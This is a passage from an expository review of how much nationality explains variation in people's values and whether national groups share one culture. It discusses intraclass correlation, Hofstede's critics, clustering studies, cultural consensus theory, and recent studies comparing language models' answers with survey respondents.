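The share, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, is 0 if every country has the same average and 1 if people within each country all give the same answer. *What is important in evaluating health care quality?*, an international comparison of patients' priorities, calls 0.15 quite high and cites a median of 0.01 for more than 1,000 variables in primary care. A share that looks tiny may therefore be ordinary.

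### Why a low share can support both sides

Suppose the share is 10%. Set the total variance at 1, so that B = 0.1 and W = 0.9, and let a survey question 1,000 people in each country. The reliability of the country averages is the proportion of their variance that reflects real differences between countries and not the luck of who answered:

reliability = B / (B + W/n) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000) ≈ 0.99

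A second survey of different people would rank the countries in almost the same order. Akaliyski and colleagues rely on this consistency when they appeal to aggregation.

Now take two countries whose averages differ by one between-country standard deviation, √0.1 ≈ 0.316. This is a fairly ordinary gap, slightly smaller than the average gap between two countries picked at random. Pick one person from each country. If answers follow a bell curve, the difference between the two people has an average of 0.316 and a standard deviation of √(0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 1.342. The person from the higher-scoring country then outscores the other with probability

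Φ(0.316 / 1.342) = Φ(0.236) ≈ 0.59

where Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Someone who always bet on the higher-scoring country would win 59% of the time, against 50% for someone who tossed a coin.

The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Between-country share | Reliability of averages, 1,000 people per country | Chance that the person from the higher-scoring country outscores the other | Reduction in typical error from knowing a person's country |
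|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.910 | 53% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 0.977 | 56% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.991 | 59% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.996 | 64% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.999 | 76% | 29% |

The last column compares two ways of guessing a stranger's answer. One uses the average for all countries, and the other uses the average for the stranger's own country. At a share of 10%, switching from the first to the second lowers the typical error only from 1 to √0.9 ≈ 0.95.

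A larger survey makes the averages more reliable but doesn't improve guesses about individuals. A defender of national categories who cites the 0.99 reliability of the averages and a critic who cites the 59% chance about individuals are therefore both correct.

Averaging answers by country also helps less when few people answer. Each question for Myung and colleagues' benchmark was answered by five people per country. If 10% of the variation in answers lies between countries, an average of five people has a reliability of only 0.36. If the share is 50%, the reliability is 0.83. A few annotators may therefore be enough for customs that most people in a country know, but a poor source for attitudes on which they differ.

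### What surveys of people have found

One of the low estimates is Hofstede's own. McSweeney, in *Fashion founded on a flaw*, quotes him as stating that nationality accounted for "only 4.2 per cent" of the total variance in the IBM employees' answers. Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang reanalysed Hofstede's data in 2005. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, report Gerhart and Fang's result as 1–7%, while McSweeney reports it as roughly 2–4%. McSweeney also cites a review by Daphna Oyserman and colleagues in which country explained 1.2% of the variance in individuals' scores for individualism, the most studied of Hofstede's dimensions.

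These figures make it hard to defend any use of Hofstede's scores to describe individuals, though they don't refute his claims about averages. Hofstede himself warned against using the scores this way, but McSweeney complains that he often ignored the warning, for instance when he used the United States' masculinity score to explain its aggressive industrial relations.

The 4.2% probably understates how much compatriots have in common, because single answers are noisy. If noise made up half the variance, removing it would raise the figure to 8.4%. The effect of sampling only IBM employees is harder to assess, because including farmers and unemployed people would have increased the differences within countries but also those between rich and poor countries.

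Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three datasets that measured values in different ways. The datasets covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359 people), and representative samples from 62 countries (84,887 people). They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, competence and relationships with others as highly important. Only values about conformity seemed to be good candidates for meanings shared specifically within a nation.

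Fischer and Schwartz also considered whether the surveys had missed real differences. A Swede and a Nigerian might each judge how traditional they are by comparison with their neighbours, and so give the same answer while living very differently. The researchers ruled out this explanation, along with differences in how people use rating scales.

Their finding is a reason to be careful with the phrase "most variation lies within countries", which suggests that people in the same country disagree deeply. The between-country share of variance is a ratio, so it can be low even when people in each country largely agree. If people in every country rate independence at 5 or 6 out of 6, with the same mix of 5s and 6s everywhere, all the variance lies within countries, though people hardly disagree.

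The share also depends on the subject. *Personality traits across countries* found that country explained an average of 1.8% of the variance in personality traits. For people's first impressions of others, *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* found 1.4%. *Les Misérables*, an analysis of 1.8 million responses to surveys by the polling company Gallup, found much more for one measure of unhappiness than for another:

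| What researchers measured | Between-country share |
|---|---|
| Individualism scores | 1.2% |
| Impressions of other people's traits | 1.4% |
| Personality traits | 1.8% |
| Answers about work values at IBM | 4.2% |
| Anger, stress, sadness and worry on the previous day | 8.6% |
| Low satisfaction with life | 23.9% |

No single percentage describes how much nationality matters. The two Gallup figures come from the same survey, so differences in sampling can't explain the gap between them. People presumably judge their lives partly by income, safety and public services, which differ greatly between countries, while bad days happen in every country.

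### Occupation and wealth as rivals

Country's low share of the variance would matter less if every other label captured even less. Taras and colleagues tested this by pooling 558 studies that had used Hofstede's first four dimensions or close equivalents. They sorted the results into 32 countries and groups of countries and found that 16–21% of the variance lay between these categories. They then sorted the same results by other characteristics.

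Occupation, divided into seven categories from workers and clerks to top managers and students, accounted for about half the variance in power distance and for more of the variance in individualism than country did. Socio-economic status gave similar results, but Taras and colleagues derived it largely from occupation, so this adds little independent evidence. Age and gender accounted for little of the variance.

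These percentages describe differences between samples, not individuals. Each data point is the average of one group of respondents in one study, such as the managers of a firm or the students in a course. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, which is probably why the share for country is several times Hofstede's 4.2%. When Taras and colleagues write that about 80% of the variation lies within countries, they mean variation among samples from the same country. Similarly, occupation accounts for half the variance between group averages, which is much less than half the variance between people.

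Taras and colleagues prefer occupation to country even for masculinity, although country explained 18.5% of the variance and occupation 12.8%. They point out that country had an unfair advantage because it divided the data into 32 categories and occupation into only seven. To correct for this, they used the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, adjusting for the number of groups and data points. It was 18.3 for occupation and 6.2 for country. This is a good reason to give occupation a larger part in a theory of values, since its seven categories explain about 70% as much of the variance as the 32 countries do. The argument is weaker for a developer, who can store 32 labels as easily as seven and wants the ones that predict best.

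Taras and colleagues searched for groups with similar values without fixing the number of groups in advance, and wealth was a major factor in the groups they found. For individualism, four groups fitted best, and they differed mainly in personal status and national income. The researchers suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to a Shanghai lawyer's than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

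However, several of the characteristics that outperformed country in their tests are national measures. Economic freedom, corruption and long-term unemployment each have one value per country in a given period, so they can't distinguish the Manhattan lawyer from the construction worker. They can help explain why national averages differ or change, but they don't show that researchers should have grouped people by something other than country.

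Data from individuals give less support to class as a marker of cultural difference. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) used World Values Survey answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries to compare them on 22 measures, including values, moral attitudes and trust. Countries differed from one another more than income groups or education groups did. The disagreement with Taras and colleagues may arise partly because respondents rated their income relative to others in their own country. A well-off Yemeni and a well-off American could therefore belong to the same income group despite a large difference in what they can buy.

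Hanel and colleagues also expressed the differences between countries' averages as the overlap between their people's answers. Yemenis trusted science more than Americans by about half a standard deviation, which psychologists call a medium-sized difference, but the two sets of answers overlapped by 80%. The largest gap was between India and Libya, whose answers overlapped by only 42%, though people in both countries trusted science on the whole. The average difference across all 1,770 pairs of countries was 0.31 standard deviations, about what one would expect if 7% of the variance lay between countries.

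This evidence concerns values and attitudes, whereas many cultural benchmarks test knowledge of food and holidays. Taras and colleagues allow that country may be the best available label for language, customs and artefacts, which make up much of what cultural NLP tests. They don't expect their two lawyers to eat the same food or keep the same traditions. However, *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* collected the everyday examples that people in different countries attach to abstract values, and found that in most cases these concrete examples also varied more within countries than between them.

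### Whether smaller groups cluster by nation

Another test starts with groups smaller than a nation and checks whether they cluster by nation. Researchers average the answers within each group, and a program joins the groups with the most similar patterns, without using any information about their countries. If groups from the same country still end up together, nationality must have some connection with how people answer.

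Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, did this with World Values Survey data from 299 administrative regions in 28 countries. Seven of the countries were in sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial borders make the test hardest to pass. As van Pinxteren reports, 58 of the 64 African regions grouped with others from their own country. He repeated the exercise with ethnolinguistic groups, meaning groups defined by ethnic community or home language, from the Afrobarometer survey of 2014–15. The study by Minkov and colleagues that compared 85 such groups belongs beside these two:

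| | Minkov and Hofstede, 2012 | van Pinxteren, 2019 | Minkov and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Administrative regions | Ethnolinguistic groups | Ethnolinguistic groups |
| African countries | 7 | 26 | 25 |
| Questions | 26 on values | 32, mostly on politics and government | Attitudes to gender equality, homosexuality, foreigners, authority and religion |
| Grouped with their own nation | 58 of 64 (91%) | 126 of 187 (67%) | 82 of 85 (96%) |

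The unit of comparison can change the result because averaging across a region may hide the differences a researcher is looking for. For example, if a country has two peoples, one averaging 2 on some question and the other 8, and both live in equal numbers in the north and the south, each region averages 5. A researcher who compares regions will find a uniform national culture, even though the two peoples differ by six points. If one people lived in the north and the other in the south, comparing regions would also show the gap.

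Governments draw regions for their own purposes, and some have deliberately drawn them to split ethnic groups. Comparing regions also gives some countries a weight out of proportion to their size and diversity. Van Pinxteren points out that Minkov and Hofstede used 12 regions for Rwanda, which is small and fairly homogeneous, and five for Ethiopia, which is large and diverse. Rwanda supplied nearly a fifth of their African regions.

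The choice of countries explains little of the gap between 91% and 67%. In the five countries that both studies covered, 41 of 47 regions (87%) grouped by nation, but only 20 of 32 ethnolinguistic groups (63%) did. The contrast is clearest in Zambia, where six of the nine regions fell into one cluster while the four ethnolinguistic groups fell into four different ones.

The unit of analysis can't be the whole explanation either, because Minkov and colleagues also used ethnolinguistic groups, and only three of theirs failed to join their national cluster. The questions differed too. Several of van Pinxteren's were about the president's performance or the direction of the country. People who live under the same president may rate him similarly for reasons that have little to do with culture, which would make groups from one country look more alike. The same questions would make those groups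 look more different where politics follows ethnic lines. The Kikuyu in Kenya formed their own cluster while the president was Kikuyu, which may reflect who held power as much as Kikuyu values.

Two other details affect van Pinxteren's 67%, in opposite directions. He counted the largest set of a country's groups that fell into the same cluster, so every country contributes at least one group, even Zambia, where no two groups clustered together. This raises the figure slightly. He also included groups with as few as 50 respondents. On a question with a between-country share of 10%, the average of 50 people has a reliability of about 0.85, so some groups may have fallen outside their country's largest cluster by chance, which would lower the figure.

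The Ewe, whom a colonial border divided between Ghana and Togo, support both readings. Ghana's Ewe grouped with other Ghanaian peoples, the Akan, Dagomba and Ga. Togo's Ewe grouped with some other Togolese peoples and with the Adja and Fon of Benin. Living in Ghana seems to have made the Ewe there more like their compatriots, while the border between Togo and Benin made much less difference. Van Pinxteren concludes that national culture is a useful idea in some African countries and not in others. Liberia's 12 groups all fell into one cluster, while Uganda's 14 were spread over nine.

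Religion has so far captured less cultural difference than nationality in tests of this kind. Minkov's *Do religions account for important cultural differences?* compared 100 religious groups in 27 African countries and found no cluster of believers from different countries. Variation was far greater between nations than between religions. The study measured cultural modernization, as the 2021 comparison broadly did, so it adds little evidence about other parts of culture.

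Passing such a test doesn't make the nation the only valid unit. Minkov has since applied a stricter test to regions inside one country. In *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* (2023), he, Boris Sokolov and colleagues propose that a set of regions counts as cultural units if an established dimension reappears among them with similar causes and consequences. In answers from 18,768 people in 60 regions of Russia, individualism reappeared and, as among countries, was associated with wealth, climate-related geography and rates of innovation. The regions passed, although the team doubts that regions of small, less diverse countries would.

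### How closely Europeans match language models

None of these studies involved a language model. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) applied the question of country versus class to the cultural alignment of language models. They compared the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel with those of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, two of which were the same Mistral model at different levels of reasoning effort. The human answers came from the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey and covered personal values, trust, climate change, gender equality, gay rights and European unification.

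The team asked each model each question 20 times in English, took the most common answer, and scored how close each respondent's answer was to the model's. If a person answers 2 on a six-point scale and the model answers 4, they are two steps apart and the score is 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67. A person's alignment with the model is the average of these scores over the questions that every model answered.

Wightman and colleagues tried to predict this alignment from the person's country, from 15 socio-demographic factors such as education, income, occupation and religion, and from both together. They tested each prediction on people whose data they had not used to make it. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. For every model, country explained about as much as all 15 factors combined, or more.

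Using both worked considerably better. The best combined predictions explained from 27.8% of the variation for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Country therefore adds information that people's education, income and religion don't capture. A method that allowed these factors to interact with country did only moderately better than one that added their effects, so the link between, say, education and alignment seems to be similar across most of Europe.

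These percentages are much higher than Hofstede's 4.2%, partly because each person's score averages dozens of answers, which removes noise. They are also based on how closely people's answers match a model's, rather than on the answers themselves, so people who disagree can get the same score. If a model answers 3 on a five-point question, a person who answers 1 and a person who answers 5 are equally aligned with it, and a country divided between the two would look perfectly uniform. This problem is worst for models that often choose the middle of the scale, as Mistral Large and one of the Claude Opus models did (version 4.7 in the paper's main discussion, but 4.6 in its appendix). Wightman and colleagues checked their results against an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint and concluded that this tendency doesn't explain the main patterns, though it may contribute to some of them.

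On average, people in Sweden were closest to the models and people in Bulgaria were furthest away, with a gap of about 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1. The widest gap for any social factor was 0.051, between Protestants at one end and Muslims and Orthodox Christians at the other. People who found it easiest to live on their household income were 0.0385 closer to the models than those who found it hardest, and women were about 0.01 closer than men.

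Sweden and Bulgaria also differ in wealth, schooling and religion, so the gap between them might only reflect these differences. To test this, the team weighted each national sample to roughly match the European mix of characteristics, giving more weight to people who were typical of Europe but unusual for their own country. This reduced the spread of the country averages by only 1–8% for nine of the models and by 15% for Mistral Large.

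This is good evidence that country differences are more than differences in composition. However, the weighting left noticeable imbalances in religious denomination, the factor with the widest gap, so some of the remaining difference between countries may be due to religion. The analysis also does not separate other possible sources of that difference, such as laws, newspapers, schools and a common history.

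The result changed when Wightman and colleagues looked only at 21 questions from a standard questionnaire about personal values. Each question describes an imaginary person, such as one who thinks it is important to be rich, and respondents say how much that person is like them. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country explained much less of the variation than it did on the full set of questions, and less than the socio-demographic factors did. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country still explained much more than those factors.

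Wightman and colleagues think the broader questions may capture a country's political climate and media. That would fit Fischer and Schwartz's survey finding that Europeans in different countries largely agree on which personal values matter. These countries still have different governments and different arguments about the European Union, and two people who care equally about fairness can live in countries where it means different policies. A researcher who reports that a model is "aligned with Swedes" therefore has to say whether this concerns values or opinions on public issues, because nationality is more informative about opinions.

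The study covers one of the richer parts of the world, and the models answered only in English. A sample that included India and Nigeria would contain larger differences between countries, and nationality would perhaps account for a larger share of the variation, but the European data cannot confirm this.

### What a country label can be used for

The best-supported use of nationality is comparing national averages. If an audit finds that a model is closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians, and the survey had at least a thousand people in each country, the difference is unlikely to be due to sampling error. A developer can act on it by collecting more Bulgarian data or hiring Bulgarian reviewers. The audit should also report results by education, income and religion, because a model could move closer to the Bulgarian average by better matching graduates in Sofia while remaining as far as before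 from Bulgarian Muslims.

Country is also a sensible default for facts that borders determine, such as currency and law, where the between-country share is close to 100%.

Country is a weak first guess at a user's attitudes. In the earlier example, two countries were one between-country standard deviation apart on a question with a share of 10%. If that question were how deferential a letter should be, a developer might set the chatbot to write deferential letters in the higher-scoring country and direct ones in the other. About 57% of users in each country would fall on the side of the midpoint that the setting assumes, so it would be wrong for the other 43%. That may be slightly better than choosing one style for everybody, but asking each user one question about what she wants would probably do much better. Once she has stated a preference, there is little reason to let the national average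 overrule it.

The evidence does not support telling a model to "answer as a Ugandan" and treating the reply as the Ugandan view. Even the averages of Uganda's ethnolinguistic groups didn't cluster together, and individuals vary far more than averages do. To represent Ugandans, a researcher would have to reproduce the distribution of their answers and which people give which answers.

Between these cases, a team can often work out how much of the variation in people's answers nationality captures before it builds anything. The World Values Survey, the European Social Survey and Afrobarometer all release individual answers, so calculating this share for a particular question takes an afternoon. If the share is 40%, a national answer key will misrepresent some people but still be quite informative. A team that finds a share of 3% should look for a label that captures more of the variation or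 drop the idea of one correct answer per country.

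## Whether the members of a group share one culture

Researchers can find the most common answer among any set of people, even the passengers on one train. A benchmark can therefore contain an Indonesian answer to every question even if Indonesians don't share a culture. Finding that much of the variation in answers lies between countries also doesn't show whether the people within one country share a culture, because they might draw on a single set of answers, two rival sets or no shared set.

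Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a formal test of whether a group shares one culture, prompted by a problem in fieldwork. An anthropologist who asks villagers which diseases are contagious gets conflicting replies, and knows neither the local answers nor which villagers know them. Cultural consensus theory estimates both from the pattern of agreement. Tennis players agree about the rules of tennis more than other people do, and by the same reasoning, a villager who often agrees with the rest probably knows more.

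### Finding the answers without a key

The theory assumes that one answer key applies to everybody in the sample. It also assumes that people answer independently, so any agreement between them comes from the key and not from copying. Finally, it assumes that the questions are equally hard, so each person is equally likely to know the answer to every question. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that the method tolerates fairly large departures from this last assumption.

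A person's competence, D, is the probability that she knows the answer to a question. When she doesn't know, she guesses among the L options. Suppose two people with competences of 0.7 and 0.6 answer true-or-false questions. They can give the same answer in four ways:

- both know it: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- the first knows it and the second guesses right: 0.7 × 0.4 × ½ = 0.14
- the second knows it and the first guesses right: 0.6 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.09
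- neither knows it and they make the same guess: 0.3 × 0.4 × ½ = 0.06

They should therefore agree on 71% of the questions. The general formula for persons i and j is

expected agreement = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

A researcher sees only the 71% agreement rate and has to infer the two people's competences from it. With two options per question, doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 removes the effect of guessing and leaves 0.42, the product of the two competences. Finding each competence separately requires a third person. If that person agrees with the first on 67.5% of the questions and with the second on 65%, the corrected figures are 0.35 and 0.30. The researcher can then calculate the first person's competence as √(0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30) = 0.7 without knowing any of the correct answers.

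The researcher then infers the answer key by giving more weight to the answers of more competent people. For true-or-false questions, a person with competence D gets a weight of ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)), so one person with a competence of 0.9 outweighs four people with a competence of 0.3 each. The result can differ from a majority vote.

Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. The competences they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those they calculated from the correct answers, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It failed on a question about the film *Spartacus* because most students wrongly believed an actor called Burton had played the title role. The method identifies what a group believes to be true, which is usually what researchers want to know about a culture.

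### One key, two keys or none

If everyone shares one answer key, a single factor, competence, should explain the whole table of corrected agreements, apart from chance. Romney and colleagues therefore run a factor analysis on the people instead of the questions. They expect everyone to score positively on the first factor, and its eigenvalue, which measures its size, to be several times that of the second. Researchers customarily require a ratio of at least 3 to 1. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, a recent study of food preferences, applies this rule to its whole sample and then to urban and rural people separately.

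Romney and colleagues describe a study in a Guatemalan town where people classified 27 diseases. On whether each disease was contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%, and the average competence was 0.82. The researcher who collected these answers had also asked which diseases needed hot or cold medicines, a distinction that many writers had taken to be part of Latin American culture. On this question, the first two factors explained 23% and 20% of the variance, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores on the first. Romney and colleagues checked whether the other 12 might form a culture of their own, but those 12 didn't share an answer key either. Each disease still had a majority answer, because 23 is an odd number, so a benchmark could have listed an answer for every disease.

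An invented example shows what happens when there are two keys. Ten Indonesians, some Muslim and some Christian, answer true-or-false questions about family holidays. Each has a competence of 0.8 in the key of his or her own religion. Two people of the same religion have a corrected agreement of 0.64. If the two keys match on only half the questions, people of different religions agree no more often than chance, so their corrected agreement is 0. The table of agreements then splits into two blocks. These are the results for different mixtures, ignoring sampling error:

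| Muslims and Christians | Questions on which the keys match | Ratio of first factor to second | Apparent competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 1 to 1 | No single estimate |
| 5 and 5 | 75% | 3 to 1 | 0.69 for everyone |
| 8 and 2 | 50% | 4 to 1 | 0.80 for Muslims, 0 for Christians |
| 8 and 2 | 75% | About 6 to 1 | 0.79 for Muslims, 0.48 for Christians |

Only the first row clearly fails the 3-to-1 rule. The rule detects two groups of similar size that disagree about a lot, but it easily misses a small minority. In the last row, the two Christians know their own customs as well as anyone, but they look like people who half know the Muslim ones. A careful analyst could still notice them, because their corrected agreement with each other is 0.64, while two people with a competence of 0.48 would be expected to have only 0.23.

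### Ten language models as members of a culture

The similarity scores used with GlobalOpinionQA compare a model with a country one question at a time, so they can't show whether the same people dissent on every question. Consensus theory uses the pattern across questions, so *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied it to language models. The study took World Values Survey answers from 10 countries on 12 subjects and asked ten models to answer as someone from each country would. Each model received six wordings of the prompt, which gave 60 sets of model answers per country.

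They used three measures. First, they estimated a model's competence by putting it in the same sample as a country's human respondents. Second, they analysed the people and the models separately and counted the questions on which the two consensus answers matched after rounding. Third, they took the share of variance that the first factor explained among the models and subtracted the share it explained among the people. A positive difference means the models agree with one another more than the people do.

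Five of the countries (Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany) have low ethnic diversity, and Pothugunta and Lalor call them single-culture. The other five (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru) they call multi-culture. Each cell gives the average for the single-culture countries, then for the multi-culture ones:

| Subject | Consensus answers that match | Models' consensus minus people's |
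|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% / 80% | +0.12 / +0.23 |
| Religious values | 80% / 100% | +0.18 / +0.17 |
| Science and technology | 48% / 36% | +0.15 / +0.20 |
| Economic values | 32% / 28% | +0.08 / +0.14 |
| Security | 37% / 77% | −0.07 / +0.08 |
| Ethical values and norms | 50% / 34% | −0.22 / −0.10 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% / 44% | −0.31 / −0.03 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave the answer that people lean towards but overstated how much people agree on it. On science and economics, the models agreed with one another, but usually on answers that were not the human consensus. On well-being, people in the single-culture countries agreed much more than the models did.

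The sample questions on well-being ask whether the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, cash or shelter in the past year, or felt unsafe at home. A German who answers "never" is reporting on her own life, not on a belief she learned from other Germans. If nearly all Germans give that answer, the cause is prosperity. The models did miss something true about these countries, but it is an exaggeration to call that a failure of cultural alignment. Romney and colleagues restrict the theory to questions that have a correct answer within the culture, but many questions in the World Values Survey ask for opinions or experiences.

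Other features of the study make its numbers hard to compare. The corruption questions have four possible answers and the science questions have ten, so an exact match is less likely on science. Each of these subjects has only about five questions. The 60 sets of model answers are far from independent, since each model supplied six of them and five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family. That alone could make the models look more unanimous than a population of separate people. The competence formula also drops the minus sign from negative scores, so a respondent who systematically contradicts the majority can look as competent as one who shares its views. In the original theory, negative scores were a sign that the group might not share a culture.

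The comparison between single-culture and multicultural countries is the weakest part of the study. Pothugunta and Lalor averaged results across the five countries in each group instead of pooling the respondents, so they did not test what happens when researchers treat different peoples as one. After a correction for testing many topics, only the gap on well-being differed reliably between the groups. Most of the single-culture countries are also rich, which may explain this difference better than ethnic diversity does. Pothugunta and Lalor also used ethnicity as a proxy for cultural boundaries when labeling the countries, although they could have used the theory to test whether Malaysians, for example, share one answer key or several.

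Still, the main warning seems sound. When a developer asks ten models what Peruvians think about science and gets similar answers, the developer learns little about how much Peruvians agree with one another.

### What a handful of annotators can establish

Consensus theory provides the best argument for small samples. Romney and colleagues calculated that if average competence is 0.7, nine people are enough to give each true-or-false question at least a 95% chance of being classified correctly, at a 99% confidence level. If average competence is 0.5, it takes 23. The calculation applies to shared knowledge, such as which diseases a town considers contagious. It doesn't justify estimating a national attitude from five people, and it assumes from the start that the people share one answer key.

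To check that assumption, a researcher needs several people who have answered many of the same questions. Two are too few, because their single rate of agreement isn't enough to estimate how much each of them knows. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models' safety and cultural sensitivity, relies on two native speakers per country. Their ratings of how sensitive an item was in their country agreed moderately, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With only two raters, a researcher can't tell whether they disagreed because one knew less or because they held different views.

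Myung and colleagues' benchmark would allow a better check in the eight places where the same five people answered every question. But even if the five Ethiopians shared a single key, that would be no evidence about Ethiopian women, because all five were men under 40.

In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) tested whether India has one set of everyday customs. Five people from each of five regions (north, south, east, west and centre) answered 611 questions each, and the researchers recorded an answer for a region only if at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had an answer to just 132 questions, and the answers were the same on 52 of those (39.4%). Regions differed on harvest festival games, for example, with southerners naming the bull-taming sport jallikattu and people in central India naming kite flying.

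The small number of usable questions is weak evidence of division. If 80% of the people in every region gave the same answer, five random participants would meet the four-out-of-five rule 74% of the time, and all five regions would meet it only 22% of the time, which is almost exactly the share of questions that were usable (132 of 611). The disagreement on the other 80 questions is harder to attribute to chance, because at least four people in one region would have to agree on one answer and at least four in another on a different one. Some of this disagreement comes from strict matching, though, as when Madhusudan and colleagues counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about festive fabrics.

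The results also raise doubts about whether each region shares one culture. Of the 515 questions that at least one region could answer, the east could answer only 54% and the west, which did best, 69%. The label "eastern Indian" therefore has much of the same problem as "Indian".

High agreement among annotators can also result from the annotation procedure. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish culture-specific norms from universal ones. Its three annotators were unanimous on 97.44% of 3,323 norms. But they were accepting or rejecting existing labels, and the team calculated the figure after removing norms with less than two-thirds agreement. The team released every vote.

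### What majority voting discards

A majority vote records only the winning answer, not how many people disagreed, why they disagreed, or whether the same people disagreed each time. Six of the benchmarks that AlKhamissi and colleagues audited use majority votes as the ground truth, including Social Chemistry 101, which had collected people's explanations.

In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,623 sensitive prompts in Arabic, on subjects such as religion, family and politics. Three native speakers, usually from different countries, rated each reply from 1 (strongly inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate) for an Arabic-speaking audience and had to justify the rating in writing. On average, pairs of annotators differed by one point.

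The team examined the 50 replies with the most disagreement out of 9,738. Each had received both a 1 and a 5, which is unsurprising for the most extreme cases, but in almost all of them the people at both extremes gave coherent reasons. Most often they disagreed about whether a suitable reply should take an explicit Arab-Islamic position or present several views evenly. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that choosing a single correct label would settle this disagreement "by fiat".

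The same disagreement complicates another of the team's findings. Annotators often marked down GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 for a secular outlook or excessive neutrality, which the team describes as false balance on "culturally settled matters". But if native speakers disagree about whether an even-handed reply is appropriate, some of these matters may not be settled. The team also asked about "widely recognized" norms and chose topics on which Arab and Western views contrast sharply, so the study probably understates disagreement among Arabs.

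The team averages the three ratings for its main scores. Ratings of 1, 5 and 5 become 3.67, which looks like mild approval although no annotator expressed it. With the ratings sorted by annotator, a researcher could use consensus theory to test whether the same people always favour the religious position. If they do, two answer keys would describe the data better than one average.

### Ignorance or dissent

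The theory is valuable because data can overrule the researcher's choice of group, as happened with hot and cold medicines in Guatemala. Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, doubts that it does this reliably. He had asked 450 people in the Ituri Forest of central Africa which foods they avoided. When he ran the analysis on different subsamples, it produced different sets of "consensual" beliefs. Random samples of various sizes from one ethnic group varied almost as much as samples from different groups. A person's competence also depended on whom Aunger grouped her with. He admits that he broke some unwritten rules of the method, for example by recoding answers in several ways, so he may have made it look more fragile than it is in ordinary use.

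His other objection is that agreement is not a reliable sign of shared culture. Americans have no traditional system for classifying foods as "hot" or "cold", yet Aunger cites a study in which they classified foods as consistently as people who have one, apparently by thinking of spices and serving temperature. The Guatemalans may share a culture despite disagreeing. Ideas about hot and cold remedies go back to Greek medicine and spread because people taught them to one another. If the townspeople shared the idea that illnesses call for hot or cold medicines but disagreed about which kind to use for nearly every illness, the test would miss the shared idea. Lupe and Patricia similarly shared a standard for being Mexican but disagreed about who met it.

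A constructivist will object most to the word "competence", because the theory treats a person who departs from the shared answers as knowing less. This assumption is reasonable for plant names. When James Boster asked Aguaruna people in the Peruvian Amazon to identify varieties of manioc in a garden, the women agreed with one another more because they knew more. The assumption is much less reasonable for the annotators who disagreed about religion. Romney and colleagues recognise that their model does not suit preferences, and they consider its sensitivity to people who "know" different answers a strength. But if the dissenters are few, as in the example of the two Christians, the analysis can pass the usual check and still score them as ignorant.

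Boster's study suggests a partial remedy, which is to ask some questions twice. When he did this, the people who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers. People who are guessing should change many of their answers, but people with a different key should not. In the example, someone with a true competence of 0.48 would repeat about 74% of her answers, because she would repeat the ones she knew and match half of her earlier guesses by chance. The two Christians, who know 80% of the answers in their own key, would repeat 90%. A benchmark team could repeat some questions to its annotators for very little money.

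Even this assumes that a person's answers stay the same from one interview to the next. Hall and Bucholtz describe a Vietnamese immigrant who spoke hesitantly about English-only laws until she learned what her interviewer thought. If a second interviewer had seemed to favour the laws, she might have answered differently again, and a retest would have classed her as guessing.

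## Whether models and benchmarks can follow cultural change

Researchers in cultural NLP use the word "dynamic" both for answers that change within a single interview, as the immigrant's did, and for a country's answers that change over decades. For AlKhamissi and colleagues, dynamics are what people do with language in a particular situation. Others mean changes in a national average from one survey to the next. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) mixes the two meanings. It describes culture as meanings and values that people keep reconstructing as their surroundings change, then tracks it through the positions of countries in successive rounds of the World Values Survey.

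Either kind of change can happen without the other. Suppose that over fifteen years a fifth of a country's adults die and as many young people come of age. If 20% of those who died approved of divorce and 70% of the new adults do, national approval rises by ten points, although nobody has changed their mind. Conversely, two friends can spend an evening renegotiating what counts as a good marriage and then give a pollster the same answers as before, so surveys, which record changes in averages well, would miss their conversation entirely.

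### How national values have moved

Inglehart's theory of value change holds that people value order and obedience if they grow up poor or in danger, and freedom if they grow up safe. It also holds that adults mostly keep the values of their youth, so when a country grows richer, its values change mainly as younger generations replace older ones.

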